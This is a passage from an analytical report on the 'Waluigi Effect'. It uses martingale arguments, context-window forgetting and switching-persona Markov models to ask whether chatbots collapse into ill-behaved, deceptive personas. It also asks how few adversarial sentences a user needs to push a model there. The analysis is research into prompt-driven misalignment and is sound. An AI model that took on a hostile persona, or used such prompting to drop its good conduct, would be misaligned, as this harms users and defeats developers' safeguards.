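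Another commenter, van Merwijk, arrived at the same figure using the example of a program that prints only zeros and one that prints random bits. The figure is what it would be if the model had picked one of the two programs at the start. Nardo agreed and called the argument in the original post "sloppy".

The argument is mistaken about imitation. Nardo wrote that no behaviour is likely for the luigi and very unlikely for the waluigi. That is true of single letters in Hebbar's example, where the waluigi writes an A half of the time. It is false of long texts, because ten As in a row are certain under the luigi and have a probability of 1 in 1,024 under the waluigi. Nardo correctly linked the asymmetry between the characters to the asymmetry of KL divergence. Each A the luigi writes provides 0.69 nats of evidence for him, whereas a B provides infinite evidence for the waluigi. But many small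 pieces of evidence can also establish which character is writing.

A more cautious waluigi doesn't change the result. If he has prior weight w and reveals himself with probability r at each line, the chance that he does so within n lines is w(1 − (1 − r)ⁿ). A smaller r delays the revelation, but the chance never exceeds w. A waluigi who never reveals himself produces exactly the same text as the luigi.

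### Why the expected weight stays at the prior

Hebbar's result is an instance of a general property of Bayesian updating. Let w be the waluigi's weight after the text so far, and let W(t) and L(t) be the probabilities that the waluigi and the luigi would write t as the next line. The model writes t with probability P(t) = wW(t) + (1 − w)L(t), and Bayes' rule then changes the waluigi's weight to wW(t)/P(t). The average of the new weight, over all the lines that the model might write, is

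sum over t of P(t) × wW(t)/P(t) = w × (sum over t of W(t)) = w

because the probabilities W(t) add up to 1. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is a martingale. Applying the calculation again at every later line shows that the expected weight stays at the prior, however long the text becomes.

In Hebbar's example, the first letter lowers the waluigi's weight from 1/2 to 1/3 with probability 3/4 and raises it to 1 with probability 1/4. The average weight is still 1/2 (3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1).

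During the discussion, Nardo proposed a more careful version of the "attractor" claim, in which the luigi's weight can only grow slowly and reversibly, whereas the waluigi's can jump to 100 per cent in a single token and stay there. This is all true of Hebbar's example. But because the waluigi's weight is a martingale, the large jumps must be rare enough to balance the small losses. Since the weight also cannot be negative, the probability that it ever reaches a level c is at most w/c, where w is its prior weight. A waluigi with a prior weight of 1 per cent therefore has at most a 2 per cent chance of ever reaching 50 per cent in text that the model writes by itself.

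One commenter defended the claim with a variant in which good behaviour becomes less and less informative. The luigi's probability starts at 50 per cent and can never rise above 80, because beyond that point more good behaviour doesn't distinguish him from a well-disguised waluigi. A revealing line immediately raises the waluigi's probability to 95 per cent. If q is the probability that a conversation ever contains such a line, then 0.95q + 0.2(1 − q) must equal the waluigi's starting probability of 0.5. So q is 40 per cent, and the other 60 per cent of conversations never collapse.

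Nardo's (2023) follow-up later that month, *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, stated the martingale property explicitly and distinguished the probabilities the model assigns to who is writing from those an observer assigns to what the model will do next. The derivation needs the two to agree, because P(t) has to be both the probability used in the update and the frequency with which t appears. The two diverge if sampling makes likely tokens even likelier, if the model updates imperfectly, or if part of the text is no longer available to it.

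### What forgetting changes

The main defence of the original claim was that a language model forgets earlier text, because it can take only a limited amount into account, its context window. Tom Shlomi pointed out that the waluigi's weight therefore cannot fall below a minimum. He also added to Hebbar's example the assumption that after writing a B, the waluigi writes only Bs, since it no longer has a reason to pretend. With a window of ten letters, the model can take at most ten As into account, so the waluigi's weight never falls below 1/(2¹⁰ + 1), or 1/1025. The chance of a B is therefore at least 1 in 2,050 at every letter, and a B is certain to appear eventually. From then on the window always contains a B, and the luigi never returns.

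Abram Demski made the same point in general terms. A model with limited memory cannot keep accumulating evidence against the waluigi, so the probability of a transition stops shrinking, and one becomes inevitable in the long run.

The length of that run depends on the window. In Shlomi's example, the average wait once the window is full of As is 2,050 letters. With a window of 20 letters it is about 2.1 million, and with one of 100 it is about 2.5 × 10³⁰. The waits are this long because the waluigi gives himself away half of the time. One who reveals himself in one line out of a hundred is much harder to rule out within a window of 100 lines. If he starts at equal odds, he still has a weight of 27 per cent after a hundred good lines, and the average wait is about 370 lines. With a prior weight of 1 per cent, it is about 27,000. The defence is therefore strongest for a waluigi who lapses about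 once per window, and it still requires a substantial prior weight.

Shlomi's assumption about the waluigi's later behaviour matters as much as the window. If the waluigi instead goes on writing As and Bs at random, as in Hebbar's original example, evidence of bad conduct also drops out of the window. After a B, it takes 2,046 letters on average before a run of ten As pushes the last B out, and the luigi's weight then jumps back to 1,024/1,025. The average wait for the next B is 2,050 letters. The text therefore alternates between the two patterns indefinitely and spends about half of its time in each, as the priors suggest. With limited memory, the collapse is permanent only if the waluigi writes Bs often enough to keep at least one in the window.

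*Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* describes a similar model with a friendly token and an unfriendly one, in which the waluigi keeps printing the unfriendly token as long as one remains in the window. The output eventually consists only of unfriendly tokens, whatever the starting text. The paper also gives a simple example of how forgetting breaks the martingale property. In the example, the window starts with a 3 and otherwise contains only 0s and 1s. The 3 is strong evidence against the hypothesis that the text is a string of bits. Anyone who knows that the 3 is about to drop out of the window can predict that this hypothesis will gain weight, which would be impossible with a true martingale.

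After reading the follow-up, Neel Nanda questioned whether forgetting matters in practice. He doubted that users often exceeded GPT-4's context window, then up to 32,768 tokens, and expected nearly all interesting behaviour to occur within it. Nardo was inclined to defer to Nanda but expected people to find ways to fill any window, for instance with facts about the user or recent news. Roger Dearnaley later added that models recall the middle of a long context less well than either end, which has a similar effect to deletion.

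The outcome also depends on which text the software deletes. The commenter Robert_AIZI pointed out that a system can keep a prefix and delete only what comes after it. If the prefix contains a marker that guarantees a luigi, the text stays friendly forever. A real system prompt offers less protection than this marker because it only describes a luigi, and by Nardo's first step that description also fits the waluigi.

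Another objection, from Tomek Korbak, is that language models give every token a probability above zero, so none of their states is strictly absorbing and a waluigi can always switch back. Nardo answered that some states would be exactly absorbing at temperature zero, a setting at which the software always picks the most likely token. But at that setting, the model in Hebbar's and Shlomi's examples never collapses. It writes As forever, because after any number of As the next letter is more likely to be an A than a B.

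Nardo accepted Demski's point about memory but conceded that collapse is not inevitable. A luigi can also fall into other near-absorbing states, such as repeating one word endlessly, and the follow-up acknowledges that a waluigi is not the most likely such state. Pope thought the vast majority were plain repetition. On this view, the very long run that the argument from forgetting relies on would often end in gibberish before any waluigi had revealed himself.

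### Characters who pretend to be bad

The third step holds only if a luigi would never produce the revealing line. Zachary Witten, who agreed with most of the post, rejected this step because stories are also full of good characters who pretend to be bad. One of his examples was Captain Renault, the apparently cynical police chief in *Casablanca*. Witten thought a user could make a hostile Sydney friendly again by treating its hostility as an act. Other commenters pointed to familiar plots in which a villain reforms or turns out to have been brainwashed.

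Nardo granted that luigis keep some weight after a hostile line, because some of them are double agents, but guessed that the weight was small. Nardo argued that a double agent would also be deceptive and would still produce the text that developers want to prevent. Another commenter supported the asymmetry by arguing that good characters who turn out to be deceitful are more common in fiction than villains who become good.

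The claim that any bad line is final holds only for a luigi who never writes one. Suppose that Hebbar's luigi writes a B once in a thousand letters instead of never. After ten As, he is about 1,014 times as likely as the waluigi. A B is 500 times as likely under the waluigi, so one B cuts the luigi's lead to about two to one, and he is still the more likely author. A second B immediately afterwards would reduce his probability to about 0.4 per cent. Whether one bad line is decisive therefore depends on how much good behaviour came before it.

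One commenter remarked that authors who plan a twist usually leave hints of it. If so, a stretch of text without hints is evidence against a concealed waluigi, even though a waluigi could have written every line.

### Whether anything is good forever

Gao's objection works only if the prior gives some weight to a luigi who never turns into a waluigi. The commenter TekhneMakre asked why the model's hypotheses should include "behave like luigi (forever)" at all. One can describe a character by his behaviour for all time, or by a rule that gives his next action after each possible history. A prior that seems to give weight to every possibility under one description may rule some out under the other.

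Suppose every character has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning bad at each line, whatever came before. At every point, a character that is still good will probably stay good for hundreds more lines, but the chance of staying good for 1,000 lines is 37 per cent, and for 5,000 lines it is 0.7 per cent. In this case there is no luigi in the permanent sense, and good behaviour is no evidence that there is one.

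Learning from good behaviour does not necessarily prevent an eventual turn either. Suppose that each character has a fixed but unknown chance of turning on each line, and that the prior treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of no turn in n lines is then 1/(n + 1). After a long run of good lines, the model correctly assigns a high probability to another good line, but the chance of such a run shrinks towards zero as it gets longer. This is because the prior gives no weight to a perfectly reliable character, although it includes characters with arbitrarily small chances of turning.

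Neither example contradicts the martingale property, because in both the prior probability of an eventual turn is already 1. The property means only that a model's own text cannot, on average, increase this probability, whatever its starting value. This holds however one divides the model into components, a choice that *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* admits is not unique. Under any division, the probability the model assigns to the text's ever containing a revealing line is a martingale.

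The training text cannot determine the starting value, because every document in it ends. A model can learn from it how often characters turn bad within the length of a novel or a forum thread, but not whether the rest would have stayed good forever. For a chatbot, the relevant quantity is the chance that it turns bad within a conversation of realistic length, and neither Nardo's argument nor Gao's objection gives a figure for it.

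### Text that the user chooses

The martingale property does not affect Theorem 1 of the Behavior Expectation Bounds, because the property describes an average over text that the model samples, while the theorem concerns one particular text. A user may choose that text precisely because the model would almost never write it. In Hebbar's example, a user who types a single B immediately raises the waluigi's weight from one half to 1, even though the model would have started with an A three times out of four.

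Wolf and colleagues' highest estimate of the ill-behaved component's prior weight is one in 66 million. Even at that weight, an exact mixture that writes all the text itself has at most about a one in 33 million chance of ever raising the component's weight to one half, but a user can raise it close to 1 with a few sentences.

In an ordinary conversation, the model's replies alternate with the user's messages. The replies do not change the expected weight of the ill-behaved component, so any expected change comes from the user's messages. Most replies lower the weight slightly, which is why the prompts in Theorem 3 are longer, and a rare one raises it a great deal. A user who writes without regard to the personas may shift the weight in either direction, but one who wants the ill-behaved component to take over can choose every message for that purpose.

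Nardo at one point suggested that the surviving waluigis might be those that each wait for a different trigger phrase. If its phrase is rare, such a waluigi would be nearly harmless in text that the model samples and would depend on someone else to supply the phrase. A later definition is closer to this idea than to spontaneous collapse. *Waluigi Effect*, the forum's short entry on the term, which Steven Byrnes last edited in July 2023, describes an effect in which people can easily prompt a chatbot to switch to the opposite personality. The entry adds that in a common situation, the person writing the prompt wants the switch and encourages it, but the company that trained the model does not want it.

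## What changes if the persona can switch

Both arguments can be rerun with one premise changed, so that the persona may switch between any two sentences. The simplest such model has two personas. Before each new sentence, the well-behaved persona switches to the ill-behaved one with probability a, and the reverse happens with probability b. The prior weight α now applies only to the first sentence. This is a hidden Markov model, because the reader never observes the persona and the chance of a switch depends only on the current persona.

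### Add the evidence, then mix

A reader who wants to know who is speaking repeats two operations. Reading a sentence multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, exactly as with fixed personas. Let q be the resulting probability that the ill-behaved persona wrote that sentence. Before the next sentence, this persona stays with probability 1 − b. The well-behaved persona, which has probability 1 − q, turns bad with probability a. The probability that the ill-behaved persona writes the next sentence is therefore

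p = (1 − b)q + a(1 − q) = a + (1 − a − b)q

Whatever the text, q lies between 0 and 1, so p lies between a and 1 − b when a + b is below 1. If one persona writes only bad sentences and the other only good ones, p is also the chance that the next sentence is bad. If each persona occasionally writes the other kind of sentence, that chance has a slightly narrower range.

The formula covers two cases from the earlier discussion. With a = b = 0 it gives p = q, which is the fixed mixture. With a = α and b = 1 − α it gives p = α whatever q is, which is the mixture whose weights are reset at every sentence. Personas that tend to persist lie between these extremes. (If a + b exceeds 1, the personas tend to alternate and the two limits change places.)

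The update predates language models. In *Stochastic models of evidence accumulation in changing environments*, Veliz-Cuba, Kilpatrick and Josić (2015) took it from earlier work and analysed how belief behaves under it. An observer, such as an animal, must judge which of two states its changing surroundings are in. When the state is fixed, belief in the correct answer tends to grow without limit. When the state can change, belief levels off, because the best strategy is to discount old evidence, and to discount it faster the more often the state changes. *Optimal models of decision-making in dynamic environments* (2018) writes the rule for equal switching rates as the sum of the evidence in the current observation and a discounted version of the previous belief.

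### A worked case

This example assumes that each sentence carries 5 nats of evidence and that log 1/α is 18, both at the low end of Wolf and colleagues' estimates. The switching rates, a = 0.001 and b = 0.01, are only illustrative because nobody has measured them for a language model. In the example, 99.3 per cent of the ill-behaved persona's sentences are bad, and the same share of the well-behaved persona's are good. The application to personas and the figures that follow are this report's own derivations, not published results.

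| Text so far | Fixed mixture: log-odds of the ill-behaved persona, in nats | Switching model: chance that the ill-behaved persona writes the next sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 good | −118 | 0.1% |
| 20 good, 1 bad | −113 | 13% |
| 20 good, 2 bad | −108 | 95% |
| 20 good, 24 bad | 2 | 99% |
| 20 bad | 82 | 99% |
| 20 bad, 1 good | 77 | 40% |
| 20 bad, 2 good | 72 | 0.5% |
| 20 bad, 17 good | −3 | 0.1% |

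After 20 good sentences, the fixed mixture needs 24 bad ones to pass even odds, while the switching model needs two. After 20 bad sentences, the fixed mixture needs 17 good ones to get back below even odds. The switching model falls below even odds after one good sentence and below 1 per cent after two.

Both models add 5 nats to the log-odds for a bad sentence and subtract 5 for a good one. They differ in the mixing step, which accounts for a possible switch. In a long run of good sentences, each one lowers the log-odds to −11.9, and mixing then raises them to −6.9, the value that corresponds to a. In a long run of bad sentences, each one raises them to 9.6, and mixing then lowers them to 4.6, which corresponds to 1 − b. The log-odds before each sentence therefore stay within a band 11.5 nats wide, and three clear sentences are enough to cross almost all of it. Mixing changes little in the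 middle of the band. After the first bad sentence in the table, it lowers the ill-behaved persona's probability only from 13.01 to 12.97 per cent.

### Consequences for the two arguments

If b is above zero, a prompt can no longer misalign the model completely. When the ill-behaved persona scores γ and the well-behaved one g, the switching model's expected score can't fall below γ + b(g − γ), whereas under Theorem 1 a fixed mixture's score can get arbitrarily close to γ. The gap is at most 2b, or 0.02 in the worked case, so switching makes almost no difference to the score of the next sentence. It matters more for long replies. Even after a prompt has made the ill-behaved persona as likely as possible, the chance that this persona writes all of the next 50 sentences is 61 per cent, and for 200 sentences it is 13 per cent.

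Misalignment is not permanent either. An ill-behaved spell lasts 100 sentences on average (1/b) and a well-behaved one 1,000 (1/a), whether or not anyone tries to restore good behaviour. In the long run, the ill-behaved persona writes a/(a + b) of the text, or 9.1 per cent. In a fixed mixture, the expected weight of the ill-behaved persona stays at α in text that the model writes by itself, because the weight is a martingale. In the switching model, the expected weight on the current persona being ill-behaved rises from one in 66 million to 6 per cent by the hundredth sentence, and continues towards 9.1 per cent. The switching model is therefore easier to return to good behaviour than the fixed mixture, but far more likely to start misbehaving on its own.

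Long aligning prefixes protect less when the persona can switch. In the fixed mixture, the user needs one more bad sentence for every good sentence in the prefix, without limit. In the switching model, the ill-behaved persona has the same 0.1 per cent weight after a thousand good sentences as after two, and two bad sentences overcome either prefix. The well-behaved persona's lead can never exceed about log 1/a, so lowering a raises the limit but doesn't remove it. If a were one in a trillion, the lead would stop growing after two good sentences, and six bad ones would overcome it.

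The starting weight α also loses its importance. Suppose one model starts with the ill-behaved persona at one in 66 million and another at one half. After two good sentences, the probability that this persona writes the next one is 0.101 per cent in the first model and 0.105 per cent in the second. Even α = 0 is no safeguard if a is positive. Three bad sentences at the start of a conversation raise the ill-behaved persona's probability to 95 per cent, whether α is zero or one in 66 million. In a fixed mixture with α = 0, that probability stays at zero whatever the prompt.

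Mathematicians who study filtering, which is the inference of a changing hidden state, call this loss of memory "stability". The lecture notes *Stochastic Analysis Seminar on Filtering Theory* (2014) describe the stability results for finitely many states as well known. According to *Estimate exponential memory decay in Hidden Markov Model and its applications* (2017), the influence of the starting point fades exponentially if every state can lead directly to every other, which here means that a and b are both positive. In one of its examples, which has three states, the last 40 observations determine the answer to within a small error. At the rates in the worked case, the guaranteed fading is slow, because the least favourable text removes only 0.6 per cent of a difference in log-odds per sentence. Clear evidence removes it much faster, as in the example with two good sentences.

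A different kind of forgetting happens even in fixed mixtures. *Phase Transitions in Nonlinear Filtering* (2014) points out that predictions of the next observation forget the starting point under much weaker conditions than beliefs about the hidden state do. Two readers who start with different values of α for a fixed mixture will make nearly identical predictions after enough text from either persona. But their log-odds will always differ by as much as they did at the start, and this difference will affect their predictions again if the text begins to resemble the other persona's. For starting weights of one half and one in 66 million, the difference is 18 nats, which is the evidence from nearly four bad sentences.

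If b is zero, the model never switches back from the ill-behaved persona, and collapse is eventually certain, as it was for the characters with a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning bad at each line. At the same rate, the probability of collapse is 63 per cent within 1,000 sentences but only 5 per cent within 50. Veliz-Cuba and colleagues identify this one-way case with change detection, which means judging whether a single irreversible change has occurred. This case comes closest to Nardo's original claim that a chatbot sooner or later turns into a waluigi and stays one. The certainty comes entirely from assuming that a is positive and b is zero, and doesn't depend on the waluigi's ability to imitate the luigi.

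### Why the proof fails and the prompt still works

The natural way to apply Theorem 1 of the Behavior Expectation Bounds is to split the switching model by the persona that writes the first sentence. The component P₋, which has weight α, then consists of texts that start with the ill-behaved persona. The theorem's proof requires P₋ to keep supplying evidence against P₊ as the text gets longer and to behave badly after every prompt, but neither condition holds when the persona can switch.

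The evidence stops growing because a text that starts with the well-behaved persona can switch to the ill-behaved one before the second sentence, with probability a. From the second sentence on, P₋ can therefore make any text at most (1 − b)/a times as probable as P₊ does. With the first sentence included, the evidence is at most 5 + log(0.99/0.001), or 11.9 nats. The well-behaved start has a lead of 18 nats, which no text can overcome, however long or bad. The probability that the ill-behaved persona wrote the first sentence never exceeds 0.2 per cent, even when the probability that it is speaking now is 99 per cent. After a few good sentences, even P₋ behaves almost exactly like P₊.

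Splitting the switching model differently doesn't help, for the same reason that the model with one rude sentence in a hundred has no suitable component. A suitable component's long-run average score would have to be at most γ, but the switching model's average is practically certain to be about +0.8, because the ill-behaved persona writes only an eleventh of the text. No component with positive weight can therefore satisfy the theorem's condition for any negative γ. If a were larger than b, a component might satisfy it for a γ close to zero, but the model would then be ill-behaved most of the time without any prompt.

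Even so, a user can get nearly the result the theorem predicts. After any prefix, three bad sentences bring the ill-behaved persona to within a tenth of a percentage point of its ceiling. The prompt length needed depends on log 1/a instead of log 1/α, so reducing a is about as ineffective as reducing α was in the fixed mixture. The theorem's practical warning therefore still holds as long as b is small, even though the proof fails. If b were 0.4, no prompt could give the ill-behaved persona more than a 60 per cent chance of writing the next sentence.

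The two rates have separate roles, which become clearer when one of them is zero.

| Conclusion | Fixed persona (a = b = 0) | Switching both ways | Good to bad only (b = 0) | Bad to good only (a = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short prompt can make the ill-behaved persona the likely speaker | If α is positive | For any α, if b is below one half | For any α | If α is positive and b is below one half |
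| Prompts can bring its weight arbitrarily close to 1 | If α is positive | No | Yes | No |
| The protection from a prefix grows without limit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| α = 0 is a complete safeguard | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Without a user, the ill-behaved persona takes over for good | With probability α | Never | Certain | Never |

### When the user's words change the rates

Constant switching rates exclude the possibility that a message in a real conversation might cause a switch as well as provide evidence of one. For example, an insult that both personas are equally likely to receive provides no evidence about which is speaking, but it could make a switch from a courteous persona to a rude one more likely. The rates a and b in the formula would then depend on the latest message.

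Suppose that after 20 good sentences a message raises a to 0.2 for a single step and is equally likely under both personas. The message doesn't change the weights in a fixed mixture. In the switching model, it raises the ill-behaved persona's weight from 0.1 per cent to 20 per cent, and one bad sentence then raises it to 96 per cent instead of 13 per cent. A message that reduces b to zero removes the ceiling on this weight for the next sentence, and with it the main difference from Theorem 1. The limits a and 1 − b still apply, but they depend on the current rates, so a user who controls the rates also controls the limits.

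Developers could also use prompts to change the switching rates. A system prompt that keeps a at one in a million gives the well-behaved persona a lead of up to 13.8 nats, which takes three bad sentences to overcome instead of two. A reminder that raises b would shorten ill-behaved spells. In both cases the protection depends on how the words affect the rates, not on how long the text is, and it lasts only as long as that effect does.

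Some developers deliberately build assistants whose personas can switch. In *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* (2026), each dimension of the assistant's personality has its own set of states and transition probabilities. The latest message and the system's estimate of the user's current personality can each change those probabilities. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) contrasts its design with MECoT, an earlier role-playing system. MECoT's transition probabilities between emotions stay fixed after deployment, whereas the newer agent edits them while running, based on its written reflections. These systems are programs built around a language model, so they show that personas that switch can work, but not that an ordinary model has them.

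Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, come closer to a measurement. They recorded the internal state of eight language models at the end of each sentence of written reasoning, for a total of about 40,000 transitions between sentences. They fitted a model in which a hidden regime governs how the state moves and can change between sentences. With four regimes, the model explained 74 per cent of the variance in the next state on held-out text, compared with 58 per cent with one regime. The regimes are phases of reasoning, such as breaking a problem down or putting an answer together, not personas.

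In a second experiment, Carson and Reisizadeh exposed two of the models to misinformation during some 3,000 chains of reasoning, each about 50 sentences long. After every sentence, they asked the model a diagnostic question and measured how strongly it affirmed the false claim. Most chains either stayed factual or swung sharply towards the falsehood. A three-regime fit (factual, uncertain and misinformed) correctly predicted the final outcome in 88 per cent of cases for Llama-2-70B and 85 per cent for Gemma-7B-IT. Misinformation in the input greatly raised the fitted probability of moving into the misinformed regime. Once there, the internal state tended towards even stronger affirmation of the false claim.

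We would expect this pattern if a user's words can change a. But the experiment compared several regimes with one, and didn't include a model that draws a regime at the start of each chain and keeps it. A fixed mixture can also produce a delayed and abrupt swing. The log-odds of the ill-behaved component may rise slowly for many sentences while its weight stays near zero, and the weight then rises from a few per cent to nearly 100 within a few sentences. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for hidden regimes than for switching between them.

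A reader who doesn't know the switching rates has to infer them, even without any direct influence from the user. *Evidence accumulation and change rate inference in dynamic environments* (2016) analyses such an observer, who has to track more quantities with every observation. Suppose the observer initially treats all values of a as equally likely, then sees one clear change to bad behaviour in ten opportunities. The chance of another at the next opportunity is 2 in 12, or one in six. Further changes are therefore more likely in a conversation where the persona has already changed several times. The starting weight still fades, but old text keeps some influence because it is evidence about the rates.

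### Mixtures over whole histories

A defender of the fixed picture can reply that the switching model is itself a mixture of fixed personas, each with its own schedule of who writes which sentence. If there are two writers to switch between, a text of 20 sentences has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible schedules, and each is a component of the mixture.

That is true, but the limit 1 − b remains, because it describes the probabilities of the text and holds however the text was produced. Among the histories in which the ill-behaved persona wrote the latest sentence, a share b of the total weight belongs to those in which the well-behaved persona writes the next one. With constant rates, the text so far cannot change this share, so no prompt can rule out a switch to the well-behaved persona.

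The rewriting also doesn't supply the permanently ill-behaved component that the theorem needs. The history in which the ill-behaved persona writes all n sentences has weight α(1 − b)ⁿ⁻¹. This weight approaches zero as the text grows, whereas a fixed ill-behaved persona has the same weight at every length. In the worked case, the history's weight is about 23,000 times smaller than α for a text of 1,000 sentences.

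The reply is an instance of a more general point, which Nardo conceded in the follow-up to the waluigi post, that a model can be divided into personas in more than one way. In the switching model, the weight of "the ill-behaved component" is one in 66 million if one divides texts by who writes the first sentence and 6 per cent if one divides them by who writes the hundredth, although the probabilities of all texts are the same in both cases. A model therefore has a low α only relative to a particular choice of components. Wolf and colleagues describe their components as "one analyzable choice" among ways of modelling several personas, and they leave more realistic assumptions to future work.

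Restrictions on the personas can make the division of a model into personas unique. Suppose that 30 per cent of a model's opening sentences are rude. The model could be an equal mixture of two personas who are rude 10 and 50 per cent of the time, or it could be three-quarters a persona who is rude 20 per cent of the time and one-quarter a persona who is rude 60 per cent of the time. If each persona writes its sentences independently, longer texts can distinguish the two descriptions, because a text opens with two rude sentences 13 per cent of the time under the first and 12 per cent under the second. If a persona's sentences can depend on earlier ones in any way, both descriptions can match every observation.

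### The strong and the weak claim

Calling a persona fixed can therefore mean two things. The strong claim is that each persona draws all its sentences independently from one unchanging distribution. The weak claim is only that something was drawn before the text began and stays the same, while the behaviour it produces may depend on everything written so far. Calculations that give every rude sentence the same number of nats rely on the strong claim. Theorem 1 uses an assumption between the two, in which a component's sentences may depend on one another but the component must stay both bad and distinguishable.

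Under the strong claim, the order of the sentences does not affect what comes next, so an effect of order would refute it. Conversely, by de Finetti's theorem, if order never affects the probability of a text of unlimited length, the text has the same statistics as a mixture of this kind. In the worked case, 20 good sentences and two bad ones leave a fixed mixture at −108 nats in any order. In the switching model, the chance that the ill-behaved persona writes the next sentence is 95 per cent if the bad ones come last and 0.1 per cent if they come first. Shuffling an ordinary conversation would mostly produce nonsense, so a fair test needs material that makes sense in any order, such as separate questions with their answers.

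Another test is what happens after the model writes a good sentence following 20 bad ones. Under the strong claim, the ill-behaved persona has made one of its rare exceptions, and the chance that the next sentence is also good is still about 0.7 per cent. In the switching model, the chance is about 60 per cent, because the good sentence may mean that the other persona has taken over.

Simpler statistics are less informative. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) labels each turn of a conversation by whether a given phenomenon is present, then measures how often presence follows presence and absence follows absence. The two frequencies add up to 1 if the previous turn makes no difference, and to more than 1 if behaviour tends to carry over. But fixed personas produce carry-over too. Suppose the phenomenon appears in 90 per cent of turns in half of the conversations and in 10 per cent of turns in the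 other half, with each turn independent of the others in its conversation. Across all conversations, presence then follows presence 82 per cent of the time, and absence follows absence equally often. The sum is 1.64, even though no conversation switches persona.

*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted a Markov chain to how models change their answers to mathematics questions over several turns. The chain's simulated accuracy at the tenth turn was within 0.38 per cent of the true value for GPT-4.1-nano and within 3.76 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The chain describes average accuracy well, but different mixtures of stable and unstable questions can give the same average. The fit therefore doesn't show whether each question has a fixed chance of a correct answer or whether something about the model changes along the way.

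The weak claim cannot be refuted without further limits, because a fixed persona can include behavior that changes over a conversation. If behavior steadily worsens or recovers, that alone does not show that one persona has replaced another.

Evidence can refute a weak claim that has a condition attached, for example that some component has positive weight and stays bad for as long as the text continues. One test would be to give a model an ill-behaved prompt, let it continue many times without further input, and record the share of continuations that are still ill-behaved after each sentence. A permanently bad component would make this share level off at the component's posterior weight. If the ill-behaved persona instead has a constant chance b of 0.01 of leaving at each sentence, the share in which it has never left falls to 37 per cent after 100 sentences and to less than one in 20,000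 after 1,000. A share that keeps falling towards zero would count against a permanently bad component, though it would still be compatible with many fixed personas that each become well-behaved at a different time. If b were one in a million, the ill-behaved persona would stay for all 1,000 sentences in 99.9 per cent of continuations, so a test of that length could not tell it apart from a permanently bad one.

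## Whether models add up evidence as a fixed mixture predicts

Wolf and colleagues' Llama 2 curves do not show whether a chat model contains a persona that stays fixed. Other researchers have come closer to a test by putting examples of a behaviour into a model's context and measuring how the next answer changes. Under the strong claim, in which a fixed persona draws each sentence independently, every example of the persona's behaviour supplies the same evidence on average. If the persona has prior weight w and each example supplies e nats, then after n examples

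log-odds of the persona = log(w/(1 − w)) + en

The log-odds rise in a straight line, and the order of the examples makes no difference. The persona's probability follows an S-shaped curve, which is flat while the persona is improbable, steep around even odds and flat again near certainty. The prior determines where the midpoint lies. If each example adds half a nat of evidence, a persona that starts at 1 per cent reaches even odds after about nine examples, and one that starts at 0.01 per cent does so after about 18. Both take about nine examples to go from 10 to 90 per cent.

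A switching persona also produces an S-shaped curve. Consistent examples quickly outweigh a small prior, and the curve then levels off near 1 − b, where b is the chance that the persona switches before the next sentence. If b is 0.01, the top of this curve is only one percentage point from that of a fixed persona, so the shape alone is weak evidence that a persona is fixed.

### Curves that fit equally well

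In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived a curve from Bayes' rule, assuming that every example supplies the same evidence. They compared it with three curves not derived from Bayes' rule: a power law, a bounded power law and a logistic curve.

Arora and colleagues began with small language models trained from scratch on text from five artificial sources, with one source per document, so a fixed mixture correctly describes this text by construction. They fitted each curve to the first 5 per cent of the data points and used it to predict the rest. The Bayesian curve did best, with a typical error of 4.9 per cent of the average probability, against 6.2 per cent for the power law, 8.1 for the logistic curve and 11.4 for the bounded power law.

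The Bayesian curve lost its advantage when Arora and colleagues fitted the curves to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The contexts contained reasoning questions, personality questions or harmful requests. The Bayesian curve had an average error of 16.3 per cent, compared with 16.0 to 16.8 per cent for the other three, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. They conclude that real models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian inference, but do not claim to have proved that the models are Bayesian.

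The logistic curve had the lowest average error, and it implies a different way of adding up evidence. Apart from constants that set its floor and ceiling, its log-odds grow with the logarithm of the number of examples, n, so the kth example contributes in proportion to 1/k. This is the η = 1 case of Wolf and colleagues' fading evidence. Suppose that post-training cuts a persona's prior a thousandfold, or 6.9 nats. If each example adds half a nat, 14 more examples make up for the cut. If the log-odds instead rise by 2 for each unit of log n, it takes 32 times as many examples. Both curves are consistent with the finding that many in-context examples of a suppressed behaviour can weaken a model's refusals, but they differ in how much a smaller prior helps.

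### Personas, examples and steering

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) studied personas directly in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. Their five main personas included a psychopath, a narcissist and a moral nihilist. Each question asked whether the model would make a given statement, and the in-character answer was "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half. They placed up to 128 questions with in-character answers in the context of Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the probability of an in-character answer to the next question.

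They also steered the model by adding a vector to its internal representation. The vector was the average difference between the representations of in-character and out-of-character answers. They fitted the formula

log-odds = L₀ + hm + kNᶜ

where L₀ is the starting value, m the strength of the steering and N the number of examples, while h, k and c are fitted constants. An exponent c of 1 gives the straight line of the strong claim. Bigelow and colleagues allowed c to be smaller, so that each further example adds less than the one before.

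For steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The formula also predicted the number of examples at which the persona reaches even odds, with a correlation of 0.97. Results were similar for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B, though the largest model adopted a persona after only a few examples.

The study's best evidence for a Bayesian description is how the midpoint moved. Steering towards a persona reduced the number of examples needed and steering away from it increased that number, as a change in the prior would. But the study tested the formula on held-out steering strengths rather than longer contexts, so the high correlations don't show whether it can predict behaviour after more examples. The exponent also doesn't come from a theory of fixed personas. Bigelow and colleagues introduced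 it because earlier experiments had found that predictions improve as a power of context length.

A switching model could also explain the steering results. In a switching model, a change to the starting weight soon stops mattering, but steering is still active when the language model answers and could be changing the switching rates. Intervening only at the beginning of the text would be a better test, because the effect on the log-odds should persist if the persona is fixed and fade if it can switch.

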